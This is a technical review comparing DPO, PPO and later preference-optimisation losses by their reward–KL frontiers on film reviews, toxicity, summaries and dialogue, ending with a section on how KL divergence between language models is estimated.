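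Rafailov and colleagues offered a theoretical explanation for why PPO fell short. Part of the reward depends only on the prompt. For example, nearly every continuation scores low after "A dreadful" and high after "A wonderful". This part does not affect which policy is best, but it adds noise to PPO's updates unless PPO subtracts a good estimate of it. PPO has to train an extra network to produce that estimate. In DPO, this part cancels because the two continuations in each pair share a prompt.

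The diagnosis is plausible, but poor settings or stopping training too early would produce the same plot. In the 2019 sentiment task, PPO was also well below the best possible curve until Ziegler and colleagues trained it longer. Rafailov and colleagues trained until convergence, but a run can stop improving while still far from the optimum.

### Missing baselines and error bars

Rafailov and colleagues list best-of-n among the paper's baselines, but the film-review sweep includes no runs of it. They already had a reference model and a classifier, so with little extra work they could have scored a few hundred samples per prompt and plotted a whole curve of reward against KL. On other tasks, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-n stays close to the highest reward possible at a given KL, so this curve might have shown how much DPO's reward could still be improved. Reweighting the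 same samples, as Ziegler and colleagues had done, would have estimated that maximum at low KL.

Rafailov and colleagues also mention no error bars or repeated seeds for DPO or PPO in their description of the experiment. Each run contributes a point every 100 steps, but points from the same run are not independent. The frontier then keeps only the best points, which favours evaluations that scored well by chance. A gap as wide as the one they reported is unlikely to be pure chance, but its average size over seeds is unknown.

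Two papers from 2025 show how much this can matter. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* compares PPO with a rival algorithm on summaries and dialogue, varying the KL penalty to get points along the whole curve. The two frontiers differ in places, and the paper attributes most of the difference to noise. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts error bars on such curves. Runs with different seeds never land on exactly the same KL values, so the researchers interpolate each run's curve onto a fixed grid of KL values, then resample the runs at each grid point to get a 95% confidence interval. They had three seeds per method, which is few for this purpose.

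In the same paper, DPO runs on summarization got worse with longer training, so the researchers stopped them at 100,000 samples. The choice of stopping point therefore affects how good a method looks.

### Can KL rank algorithms?

Before the DPO paper, Gao and colleagues had warned against using KL to compare amounts of optimisation across algorithms, since PPO used far more KL than best-of-n for the same effect. They also argued more generally that changes unrelated to the reward can increase KL, and that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a lot while barely increasing it.

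If a policy learns to write warmer reviews and also happens to switch from American to British spelling, the change in spelling increases the KL divergence without increasing the reward. If a policy puts a particular insult into 1% of its reviews, where the reference model would do so once in a billion, the insult adds only 0.15 nats to the KL divergence.

Defenders of the plot reply that KL is part of the objective. Rafailov and colleagues argued that a slightly higher reward is not necessarily an improvement if it comes with a much higher KL. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses the trade-off between reward and KL as its main measure because every preference method in its comparison maximises reward under the same KL penalty. On this view, the accidental change of spelling should count against the model because it raises KL, which the objective penalises.

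The two sides are mostly addressing different questions. Gao and colleagues wanted to know how strongly a policy had been optimised against a flawed reward, and KL is a poor measure of that when the algorithms differ. The IMDB plot shows how well each method maximises a stated objective, and KL has to be counted because it is part of that objective.

If DPO's frontier is above PPO's everywhere, DPO also achieves a higher value of the KL-penalized objective at any penalty weight β. This is because DPO has a policy with the same KL as PPO's best policy for that β, but with more reward.

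Policies with equal KL do not necessarily carry equal risk. A DPO policy and a PPO policy that are both 6 nats from the reference model may have exploited a flawed reward to very different degrees, and their gold rewards may peak at different KL values. This matters little in the film-review task, where the classifier's score is the true reward by definition. It is a serious problem when the plotted reward is learned, because Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty improved the learned-reward curve without improving the gold-reward curve. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* partly guards against this by plotting a gold reward and adding head-to-head judgments by GPT-4. In its experiments, a version of DPO that collects new preference pairs during training beat ordinary DPO on both measures.

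The ranking also does not establish that DPO's reviews are better, because SiEBERT both labelled the training pairs and scored the results, and the plotted comparison included no human evaluation.

### Summaries and dialogue in the same paper

Rafailov and colleagues also compared the methods on larger models, where they had no true reward function and so could not plot a frontier. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts, and used GPT-4 to compare its summaries with ones written by people. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%, each at its best sampling temperature. PPO's results fell more as the temperature rose. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, DPO won 36% and PPO 26%.

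A direct contest between the two was less clear, because the outcome depended on the judge:

| Judge | DPO's share of wins against PPO |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, asked which summary covers the important points better | 47% |
| GPT-4, asked also to penalise irrelevant detail | 54% |
| People | 58% |

Whether DPO narrowly wins or loses depends on the wording of the question. Rafailov and colleagues used the wording that favors DPO for their main results because it agreed better with people, who liked long, repetitive summaries less than GPT-4 did. With 272 human responses, the 58% preference for DPO has a sampling error of about three percentage points, so it is probably real but modest.

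"Direct Preference Optimization" reports no working PPO model for dialogue. A publicly available one did not beat the base model at any prompt or temperature tried, so the paper uses best-of-128 as a rough substitute for PPO. DPO did about as well as best-of-128 or better, which is a reasonable result for DPO but weak evidence about PPO.

### DPO against well-tuned PPO

A year later, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reported the opposite ranking on the same dialogue data. The study tuned PPO carefully and compared it with DPO on dialogue and programming. The comparison included an iterative form of DPO, in which the latest model generates new answers, a reward model or a set of program tests labels them, and another round of training begins.

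| Task | SFT | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue: score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| APPS, introductory programming problems solved | 38.6% | – | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContest, competition problems solved | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

The dialogue models have 7 billion parameters and the programming models have 34 billion. When GPT-4 compared the dialogue answers directly, PPO won 42% of the comparisons, DPO won 30%, and the rest were ties. The gap in programming is far larger, but DPO's score of zero on CodeContest reflects a failed training run. Xu and colleagues described the model's output as meaningless code, and it is hard to know whether other settings would have prevented the failure.

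Tuning mattered enormously for PPO on programming and hardly at all for dialogue. Xu and colleagues started with a plain version that used batches of 64 and added three changes, one at a time:

| PPO version | Dialogue score | APPS, introductory |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.706 | 18.0% |
| + rescaled advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% |
| + larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3% |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% |

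An advantage is PPO's estimate of how much better an output was than expected. The first change puts these estimates on a common scale within each batch. Without any of the changes, PPO halved the model's performance on APPS. The PPO in the film-review experiment already used large batches and normalised rewards, so small batches at least can't explain its weakness there.

The last change, a reference model that slowly follows the policy, does not fit the standard plot of reward against KL because the penalty no longer measures distance from the SFT model. A policy can move far from its starting point while the penalty stays small at any moment. Xu and colleagues did not report KL from the SFT model, so we can't tell whether PPO got its higher scores by drifting further from it.

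They also argued from theory that if both methods train to their exact optimum, any policy that PPO can reach also minimises DPO's loss. The reverse is not true, because the preference pairs leave much of the policy undetermined. In a toy problem with eight prompts and eight possible responses, DPO raised the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23 even though the pairs did not cover it.

How often this happens should depend on where the pairs come from. Xu and colleagues tested this on SafeRLHF, a set of questions with pairs of answers labelled for helpfulness and safety. They started from a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on a different set of instructions, so its answers differed from those in the pairs. After DPO, 55.4% of its answers were safe. Adding SFT on SafeRLHF's safe answers before DPO raised that to 71.8%, and iterative DPO, which trains on the model's own answers, reached 99.9%.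 PPO reached 99.5% without the extra SFT.

Iterative DPO's answers were much less helpful than PPO's. On a scale where a published reference model scores zero, they averaged −2.96, while PPO's averaged +1.69. One DPO run, which left out pairs with two unsafe answers, reached +2.46, but only 80.8% of its answers were safe. PPO with the same extra round of SFT scored +4.47, and 99.6% of its answers were safe.

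The film-review task is close to the best case for DPO because it is unlikely to expose any weakness in handling unfamiliar text. The reference model generates the completions, each prompt has four of them ranked, the labels are free of noise, and continuations of "This film was" vary in far fewer ways than computer programs do.

### No settled ranking

Larger comparisons after Xu and colleagues still did not agree. For *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) ran more than 3,500 training runs at Google on summaries and dialogue, using models with 2 billion parameters. Each algorithm got the same compute budget and a search over three values for each of three settings. DPO, its relative IPO and some simpler forms of reinforcement learning were among the best methods, but PPO was not. Spangher and colleagues suspected that PPO restrains the policy too much by both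 limiting each update and penalising KL.

Their online version of DPO collects new preferences during training, so it avoids the mismatch that Xu and colleagues blamed for DPO's failures, but it also differs from the method Rafailov and colleagues tested. The judging was also rough, since it relied on a larger model that compared answers to 200 prompts and was right about 70% of the time. An equal budget is fair in one sense, but it disadvantages a method like PPO, which has more settings to tune than a three-by-three-by-three search can cover.

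Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, used school mathematics problems, with the reward given for a correct answer. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the best reinforcement-learning method solved 58.0% of the problems and DPO solved 49.1%. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, DPO was slightly ahead, 34.0% to 32.5%. The reinforcement-learning method was a variant of GRPO with no KL penalty, so these results do not compare DPO with PPO. Li did not test this method on the larger models. Its lead also disappeared on a harder set of mathematics problems, where five methods, including relatives of DPO, finished within 0.54 percentage points of one another.

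These three studies rank methods by the quality of the finished model, while the IMDB plot ranks them by reward at equal KL. A method can do better on one measure and worse on the other, so none of the three refutes the 2023 result. They do show that the result was a poor guide to which method works better on larger tasks. On those tasks, the better method has depended on where the preference pairs came from, how carefully researchers tuned PPO, and what the model had to learn.

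## 2024 to 2026: the same tests applied to DPO's successors

After 2023, researchers proposed many changes to DPO's loss, and several tested their versions on film reviews or toxicity. For each preference pair, DPO computes a margin x, which is β times the difference between the pair's two log ratios, and applies the loss ln(1 + e^(−x)). Some successors add a term to the margin, while others replace the loss function or vary β from pair to pair. The papers usually report a better reward–KL frontier than DPO's, but their set-ups differ too much for us to rank the new methods.

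### An offset that depends on the reward gap

DPO learns only which text in a pair is better. A glowing review paired with a scathing one counts the same at the start of training as two glowing reviews with nearly equal scores. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, proposed a version called ODPO that also uses the size of the difference. Its loss is

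ln(1 + e^(−(x − Δ))), with Δ = α · ln D

where D is the reward of the preferred text minus that of the rejected one, and α sets the strength of the offset. At α = 0 the method is ordinary DPO.

The justification comes from an equivalent form of the Bradley–Terry model, which adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each text's reward and picks the text with the higher total. DPO maximises the probability that the preferred text's noisy reward is higher, while ODPO maximises the probability that it is higher by at least Δ.

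For film reviews, Amini and colleagues set α = 1 and used an unusual reward scale. A review that the classifier labels positive gets 1 plus its probability of being positive, and one labelled negative gets 1 minus its probability of being negative. Positive reviews score between 1.5 and 2, and negative ones between 0 and 0.5. At α = 1 the loss simplifies to ln(1 + D·e^(−x)), and each pair starts training with weight D/(1 + D), whereas in DPO every pair starts at 0.5.

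| Preferred review | Rejected review | Gap D | Offset Δ | Starting weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% positive | 99% negative | 1.98 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| 99% positive | 60% positive | 0.39 | −0.94 | 0.28 |
| 99% positive | 98% positive | 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.01 |

The offset never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69, and it is negative whenever both reviews have the same label. ODPO therefore requires a slightly larger margin than DPO on clear pairs and a much smaller one on near-ties, and I suspect the smaller margin on near-ties matters more. Amini and colleagues also tried using D as the offset, which is always positive. That version reached a reward of about 0.8 at a KL divergence of roughly 1 nat, while the logarithmic version reached it at 0.4 nats. Both versions beat DPO, so the smaller margin on near-ties can't explain the whole gain.

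### Film reviews with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs

The reference model was GPT-2-large after supervised fine-tuning on IMDB. Amini and colleagues drew two continuations per prompt, trained DPO and ODPO at 14 values of β from 0.1 to 5, and sampled from each trained model with two random seeds, which gave 28 points per method. ODPO accounted for 100% of the points on the combined frontier with 5,000 pairs, 66% with 7,500 and 100% with 10,000.

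They also reported averages at β = 0.5, with the probability of a positive review as the reward. The table includes a form of SLiC that compares the policy's own log probabilities for the two texts and uses a fixed margin of 1.

| Pairs | DPO: KL (nats) | DPO: reward | ODPO: KL (nats) | ODPO: reward | SLiC: KL (nats) | SLiC: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
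| 7,500 | 4.13 | 0.83 | 3.09 | 0.87 | 3.56 | 0.81 |
| 10,000 | 32.32 | 0.86 | 18.73 | 0.89 | 209.42 | 0.85 |

ODPO's rewards are higher than DPO's, and the 90% confidence intervals don't overlap at any data size. Its KL values are lower, but those intervals overlap. In a separate test with 7,500 pairs, raising α from 0 to 1 tended to increase both reward and KL, so the offset may work partly by moving the policy along the frontier.

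Results differ far more between rows than between methods. Amini and colleagues noted in a footnote that KL was an order of magnitude larger with 10,000 pairs than with 7,500. At β = 0.5, DPO's KL rose almost eightfold, an increase of 28 nats, while its reward rose by only 0.03. Under the theory of Aouad and colleagues, a third more comparisons justifies at most 0.29 extra nats.

Most of this drift did not improve the tone. If the reference model's average reward is 0.5, a policy needs a KL divergence of at least 0.35 nats to reach 0.89, and ODPO's was 18.7. With noise-free labels, a wider margin always lowers DPO's loss, which may have caused the drift. But that would not explain why SLiC drifted furthest, since its loss is zero once its margin reaches 1. The runs with 10,000 pairs may instead have become unstable.

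A value of β is hard to interpret without the number of preference pairs used in training. Two papers could run the same DPO code at β = 0.5 on different numbers of pairs and report baselines that differ by 30 nats in KL divergence from the reference model.

### Toxicity: where DPO barely moved

Amini and colleagues ran the same comparison on toxicity, starting from GPT-Neo, an openly available model with 2.7 billion parameters. They took 10,000 prompts with toxicity scores above 0.3 from RealToxicityPrompts and scored the model's continuations with a hate-speech classifier. They used six values of β from 0.05 to 0.5.

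With 8,000 or 9,000 preference pairs, DPO's models were about as toxic as the reference model at every β. ODPO cut average toxicity almost in half and produced every point on the frontier. With 10,000 pairs, DPO nearly matched ODPO, and ODPO's share of the frontier fell to 57%.

The rarity of toxic text may explain this, since many pairs will consist of two harmless continuations whose scores differ only slightly. Suppose one pair has toxicity probabilities of 0.01 and 0.90, and another has 0.005 and 0.010. At the start of training, DPO gives both pairs a weight of 0.5. If the reward is one minus the toxicity probability, ODPO gives them 0.47 and 0.005, so the pair that contrasts toxic with harmless text counts about 95 times as much as the near-tie. Near-ties are a smaller problem in the more balanced sentiment tasks.

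That account does not explain why a few more pairs nearly closed the gap. A method that fails with 9,000 pairs and works with 10,000 was probably close to working already, and longer training on the smaller set might have been enough. The toxicity figures are also averages over continuations, not worst-of-25 scores, so we can't compare them with the figures for Quark or PPO.

### Token-level DPO

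Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, started from something they saw while training DPO on film reviews. They measured how far the policy's next-token probabilities had moved from the reference model's at each point in a text, and added up the results:

S(y) = sum over the tokens of y of KL(π_ref || π) for the next token

Zeng and colleagues measured S, the KL divergence between the reference model and the trained model, summed over the tokens of a review. They computed it as KL(reference ‖ trained), the reverse of the usual order. During DPO training, S grew much faster on the rejected reviews than on the preferred ones. They thought this was an inefficient use of divergence that also made the model's outputs less varied, so they designed a loss to limit it.

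Their derivation treats each token as a separate choice. For every opening stretch of text, they look for the next-token distribution that maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence. The solution has the same form as π*, with a constant Z that now depends on the text so far. Z therefore doesn't cancel between two different reviews, as it does in DPO. It does cancel if each token's value is compared with the average value of the tokens that the reference model would write at that point. Taking that average brings in the extra KL terms, and the margin becomes

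x − β · [S(rejected) − S(preferred)]

In a two-word version of the film example with β = 1, the policy has shifted the first word as before, so "great" against "dull" gives a margin of 2.71. The second words add nothing to the log ratios, but the next-word divergence is 0.1 nats after "great" and 0.7 after "dull". The first word's divergence is the same for both texts and cancels. The remaining difference of 0.6 lowers the margin to 2.11, which raises the pair's weight from 0.06 to 0.11. Training then pushes down the divergence after "dull".

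In this first version, TDPO₁, a larger S(preferred) also lowers the loss, so training has the unwanted side effect of pushing the policy away from the reference model on the preferred text. In a second version, TDPO₂, Zeng and colleagues treated S(preferred) as a constant when computing updates and multiplied the whole correction by a coefficient α.

Researchers tested TDPO₁ and TDPO₂ on GPT-2-large with SiEBERT, the classifier from the 2023 experiment, measuring reward and KL every 100 steps. Both versions earned more reward than DPO at low KL, and TDPO₂ did better than TDPO₁. Values of α from 1 to 5 made it hard to raise the reward, so the researchers settled on 0.5.

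Any real advantage behind token-level DPO's better frontier must come from how training proceeds, because its target is no better than DPO's. DPO's ideal policy is derived with the policy itself writing the rest of the review, so it lies on the best possible curve, while token-level DPO's ideal next-token choice is derived as if the reference model will write the rest. An advantage from training is plausible given what Zeng and colleagues saw on rejected reviews.

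The comparison is narrow, though, because they ran every method at β = 0.1. DPO's curve therefore shows one setting at successive stages of training, whereas Rafailov and colleagues had used four values of β. A DPO run at β = 1 might well have done better at low KL.

### Changing the divergence itself

Wang and colleagues took a more direct route in 2023 with f-DPO, which replaces the KL penalty in the objective with another measure of divergence. One choice is KL(π_ref || π). Maximising reward under that penalty gives

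r(y) = constant − β · π_ref(y)/π(y)

so the margin for a pair is

β · [π_ref(rejected)/π(rejected) − π_ref(preferred)/π(preferred)]

In the three-word example at β = 1, the shifted policy makes "great" three times as likely as before and "dull" a fifth as likely. This margin is 5 − 0.33 = 4.67, compared with 2.71 for DPO. If "dull" became a hundred times rarer than under the reference model, its term alone would be 100, compared with 4.6 for DPO. The pair would then have almost no weight, so training would stop pushing "dull" towards zero, which should preserve variety.

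Zeng and colleagues tested this version on dialogue, using a 2.8-billion-parameter model and Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences between answers. They measured accuracy relative to the preferred answers in the test set, and diversity as the entropy of 25 sampled answers.

| Method | Accuracy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.4% | 3.20 |
| f-DPO with KL(π_ref \|\| π) | 54.7% | 4.71 |
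| TDPO₁ | 60.1% | 4.73 |
| TDPO₂ | 67.3% | 4.92 |

Reversing the KL made answers more varied, as expected, but lowered accuracy by almost five points. Token-level DPO increased variety without that loss. A plot of reward against KL(π || π_ref) would be a poor test of f-DPO, because f-DPO penalises a different divergence from the one on the horizontal axis.

### A loss written by GPT-4

People derived the loss functions in the methods described so far. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 propose new ones as short programs. They trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model with each of about 100 proposed functions and scored it on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on which GPT-4 grades the answers out of 10. They gave GPT-4 each score before it proposed the next function.

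The one they named DiscoPOP mixes DPO's loss with an exponential one:

(1 − s) · ln(1 + e^(−x)) + s · e^(−x), with s = 1/(1 + e^(−x/0.05))

When the margin is clearly negative, s is near 0 and the function is DPO's loss, and when it is clearly positive, s is near 1 and the exponential dominates. The switch happens within a few tenths of zero and has an odd effect there.

| Margin x | DPO loss | DiscoPOP loss |
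|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 0.854 | 0.856 |
| −0.12 | 0.755 | 0.786 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.847 |
| 0.07 | 0.659 | 0.878 |
| 0.30 | 0.554 | 0.740 |
| 1.00 | 0.313 | 0.368 |

Training starts at x = 0, where DiscoPOP's loss rises with the margin, so the first update on every pair favours the rejected text. A local minimum at about x = −0.12 can then trap the pair. The loss favours the chosen text only once the pair has passed a local maximum at about x = 0.07. Lu and colleagues noticed this irregular shape and suggested that it might help by adding randomness to training.

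How much the dip matters depends on β, because the margin is β times the difference in log ratios. At β = 1, a margin of −0.12 is a difference of 0.12 nats, which a single update could easily cross. At β = 0.01, it is 12 nats in favour of the rejected review. This fits the film-review results at β = 0.01, where the model wrote mostly negative reviews and had an average reward of about 0.15. Lu and colleagues suspected that it was stuck in the dip. At β = 2.5 and above, the loss spiked and training collapsed. GPT-4 had designed the function only for β = 0.05.

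The DiscoPOP paper tested nine values of β and plotted the six at which training converged, from 0.025 to 1. At 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1, DiscoPOP had higher reward and lower KL than DPO. At 0.5 and 1, its reward was still generally higher, but KL rose and reward fell for both methods. A larger β is supposed to reduce KL, so something else, perhaps the learning rate, must have determined the KL in those runs. DiscoPOP's lead over SLiC and two other discovered losses was slight.

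DiscoPOP's advantage elsewhere was also small. On MT-Bench it scored 7.92, against 7.89 for DPO and 7.81 for a second DPO model, the official release of the same recipe. The two DPO models differed more from each other than DPO and DiscoPOP did. Five other discovered losses scored higher than DiscoPOP on MT-Bench. Lu and colleagues chose DiscoPOP partly for its results on the later tasks, including the film reviews, so those tasks are a weaker test of it.

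### Which frontiers can be compared

The table sets these experiments beside the 2023 one. A dash means that no figure is given.

| | DPO (2023) | Token-level DPO | ODPO, reviews | ODPO, toxicity | DiscoPOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | GPT-2-large | GPT-2-large | GPT-2-large | GPT-Neo 2.7B | GPT-2 |
| Classifier | SiEBERT | SiEBERT | DistilBERT trained on IMDB | RoBERTa for hate speech | SiEBERT |
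| Plotted score | classifier score | classifier score | probability of positive | probability of toxic | classifier score, 0 to 1 |
| Prompt length (tokens) | 2–8 | – | – | – | 2–8 |
| Continuation length (tokens) | – | – | – | – | up to 60 |
| Preference pairs | 150,000 | – | 5,000–10,000 | 8,000–10,000 | – |
| β values for DPO | 0.05, 0.1, 1, 5 | 0.1 | 14, from 0.1 to 5 | 6, from 0.05 to 0.5 | 6, from 0.025 to 1 |
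| KL direction | policy first | policy first; also reference first | policy first | policy first | policy first |
| Seeds | – | – | 2, for sampling | – | 10, for sampling |

No two columns match closely enough to overlay their curves. Token-level DPO comes nearest to the 2023 experiment, with the same base model and classifier. But Zeng and colleagues downloaded a fine-tuned model that someone else had published, so zero nats on their curves corresponds to a different reference model. DiscoPOP's experiment uses the same classifier and prompt length as the 2023 one but a much smaller model.

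Continuation length could matter as much as any of these, because sequence-level KL grows with it, but only Lu and colleagues gave a limit.

ODPO reached a reward of 0.8 at a KL divergence of 0.4 nats, while Rafailov and colleagues had set PPO's KL targets at 3 to 12 nats. These figures don't show that ODPO is ten times as efficient as PPO, because the classifiers, numbers of pairs and reference models all differ, and nobody ran PPO in ODPO's set-up.

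The usable comparisons are those each paper makes with DPO, where both methods share a model, a classifier and a set of pairs. All of them favour the new method. We can't use them to judge whether ODPO is better than token-level DPO, because each paper has a different DPO baseline. The three film-review comparisons, like the 2023 experiment, include neither a best-of-n curve nor an estimate of the best possible frontier.

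Amini and colleagues and Lu and colleagues repeated the sampling from each trained model with different seeds. This shows how much the measured reward varies between batches of text, but not how much a second training run would differ. That is a further weakness, because Ziegler and colleagues' runs had differed noticeably in KL even at the same β.

ODPO also has an advantage that the plot doesn't show. It trains on the size of every reward difference, while DPO uses only which answer has the higher reward. That is a fair use of a known reward, but the results then partly reflect the extra information, and many real preference data sets record only which answer someone preferred.

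### Summaries and dialogue

Training takes more compute on these tasks than on film reviews. One ODPO run, including evaluation, took 20 minutes on two consumer graphics cards for film reviews and 15 hours on two data-centre cards for summaries. At those rates, a sweep over 14 values of β takes under five hours for film reviews and almost nine days for summaries.

Amini and colleagues used a single β, 0.5, for summaries of Reddit posts. They took the offset from scores that people had given each summary on a seven-point scale. GPT-4 compared ODPO's summaries with DPO's on 100 posts and preferred ODPO's 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the time at five sampling temperatures. The sampling error on each figure is about five points, so only the 62% stands out from 50%. DiscoPOP did no better than DPO at summarization. GPT-4 preferred its summaries to the human-chosen ones 87.6% of the time, against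 88.3% for DPO, with an error of about one point on each. Neither result comes with a KL value, so we can't tell whether the better reward-KL frontier on film reviews carried over to summarization.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, plotted a frontier for dialogue. Their method, ε-DPO, gives each preference pair its own β by checking whether a slightly smaller or larger β would separate the preferred answer from the rejected one more clearly.

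Training a model at each β would be far too slow, so Lee and colleagues estimate the result from the two models already in memory. The best policy for β/λ is proportional to π_ref · (π*/π_ref)^λ, where π* is the best policy for β. In the three-word example, the best policy at β = 1 writes "great" 80% of the time. Setting λ = 2 raises this to 97%, which exactly matches the best policy at β = 0.5. For longer texts, they apply the formula one token at a time, which is only approximate. If the separation improves steadily as β falls, they assign the pair β/(1 + ε), and if it improves steadily as β rises, they assign it β/(1 − ε). The average over the batch becomes the starting β for the next step.

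They trained a 2-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's preference data, starting from β values of 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01. PairRM, a model that compares two answers, judged each policy's answers against the preferred ones in the test set. The plot showed each policy's win rate on the vertical axis instead of reward. It also included TR-DPO, which moves the reference model towards the policy during training.

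TR-DPO drifted further from the original reference model than DPO or ε-DPO, and did not match ε-DPO's win rate at the same KL. Its reference model moves during training, as in Xu and colleagues' PPO, so the training penalty can miss this drift. The frontier for such a method is informative only if researchers measure KL from the original reference model.

Lee and colleagues reported a higher best win rate for ε-DPO than for ordinary DPO, but did not claim that ε-DPO led at every KL value. They also compared methods on chatbot benchmarks, without reporting the methods' KL. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with ε-DPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 46.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 40.3% for DPO, and both scored 8.0 on MT-Bench. SimPO, which uses no reference model, reached 44.7% on AlpacaEval 2, and with a different base model it beat ε-DPO by 21.0% to 17.2% on one of the other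 benchmarks.

A win rate from PairRM is only a proxy, so Gao and colleagues' caution about learned-reward curves applies to this frontier too. Small gaps on such plots are also somewhat suspect, since *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* reports little difference beyond noise between its own frontiers and PPO's on these tasks.

### The film-review task in 2026

Researchers still used the IMDB task in 2026, but for narrower questions than whether DPO beats PPO. It suited *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* because a classifier can label any selection of pairs at almost no cost. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* used it to test control over a model's expressed preferences.

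## 2025: how accurately KL divergence is measured, and what it says about drift

Every KL value on these frontiers is an estimate from sampled text. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini and two colleagues, who also proposed ODPO, tested the accuracy of such estimates on the film-review task. The standard estimator was accurate enough for plotting, but a popular alternative was not. A third estimator was better than both and also improved training.

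### Why researchers have to sample

KL divergence is a sum over every text that the policy could write. GPT-2 picks each token from a vocabulary of 50,257, so a 24-token continuation has about 10¹¹³ possibilities, and without a length limit the sum has infinitely many terms. Some pairs of distributions, such as two normal distributions, have a formula that gives the KL divergence directly, but no such formula is known for neural language models.

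The divergence between two next-token distributions, however, is easy to compute, because each distribution has only 50,257 entries and a model computes all of them before it samples a token.

### Three estimators

All three estimators use texts sampled from the policy. For a sampled text y, let w be the log ratio ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)], whose expected value is the KL divergence.

- **Plain Monte Carlo** averages w over the samples. It is unbiased, meaning correct on average. But w is negative for any text that the policy is less likely to write than the reference model, so a small sample can give a negative estimate.
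- **The control-variate estimator** averages w + e^(−w) − 1. Here e^(−w) is π_ref(y)/π(y), which averages exactly 1 over the policy's output if the policy can still write everything the reference model can. The extra terms therefore add nothing on average, and they keep every value at zero or above. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, proposed this version, and several training libraries use it.
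- **The Rao–Blackwellised estimator** goes through each sampled text token by token, computes the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at each point, and adds up the results: Σ KL(π(· | text so far) || π_ref(· | text so far)). The name comes from a statistical theorem: replacing a random value with its exact average, given what is already known, never increases the variance.

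In the three-word example, the true divergence is 0.498 nats. Each estimator gives these values from a single sampled word:

| Sampled word | Probability under the policy | Plain | Control variate | Rao–Blackwellised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.6 | 1.10 | 0.43 | 0.498 |
| fine | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.498 |
| dull | 0.1 | −1.61 | 2.39 | 0.498 |
| Average | | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 |
| Standard deviation | | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0 |

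The Rao–Blackwellised estimate varies for longer texts, because the sampled words determine which next-token distributions it compares. In the two-word version, the second word's divergence is 0.1 nats after "great", 0.2 after "fine" and 0.7 after "dull", giving estimates of 0.598, 0.698 and 1.198 for the whole text. Weighted by the probability of each first word, these average 0.688, the true total, with a standard deviation of 0.18.

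This estimator adds little computing time, but it requires 50,257 probabilities per token from each model instead of one. Schulman had mentioned simpler code as one reason to estimate KL from samples, since the code then stores only the sampled token's probability.

### How the control variate fails

Suppose that more training lowers the probability of "dull" from 10% to 0.1% and raises the probability of "great" to 69.9%. The true divergence is now 0.87 nats. Under the control-variate estimator, each sampled "dull" contributes 500 − 6.2 − 1, or about 493 nats, while the other words average 0.38. About nine in ten samples of 100 words contain no "dull" and give an estimate less than half the true value. The remaining samples give estimates above 5 nats. The standard deviation for a single word is 15.6 nats, compared with 0.62 for the plain estimator.

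Schulman's tests did not show this problem because they compared two normal distributions of equal width that were close together. At a true KL of 0.005 nats, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for the plain estimator and 1.4 times for the control variate. At 0.5 nats, the figures were 2 and 1.7, so the control variate had lost most of its advantage. Extending the same calculation to 6.76 nats, the divergence in the film-review experiment, gives a standard deviation of about 3.7 nats for the plain estimator and 860 nats for the control variate.

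Multiplying the extra part, e^(−w) − 1, by a coefficient can reduce the damage. Schulman set the coefficient to 1 because the best value depends on both distributions and is hard to calculate. In the original three-word example, the best value is 0.58, which lowers the standard deviation from 0.86 to 0.33. With "dull" at 0.1%, the best value is 0.015, which lowers the standard deviation only from 0.62 to 0.57.

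### 6.76 nats on film reviews

Amini and colleagues used Hugging Face's GPT2-IMDB as the reference model and trained a policy from it with DPO on 5,000 examples from the IMDB training set. They picked 512 reviews from the evaluation set, took a prompt of 2 to 8 tokens from each, and drew 4,000 continuations per prompt, about two million in total. The table shows the estimated KL and the standard deviation of each estimator when it uses 1, 5 or 10 of those samples per prompt.

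| Estimator | KL (nats) | 1 sample | 5 samples | 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 6.76 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Control variate, coefficient 1 | 6.28 | 2.54 | 1.13 | 0.79 |
| Control variate, best coefficient | 6.76 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Rao–Blackwellised | 6.76 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The standard deviations appear to describe the average over all 512 prompts. If so, the estimate from a single text for a single prompt has a standard deviation of about 0.16 · √512, or 3.6 nats, close to the 3.7 nats expected for normal distributions.

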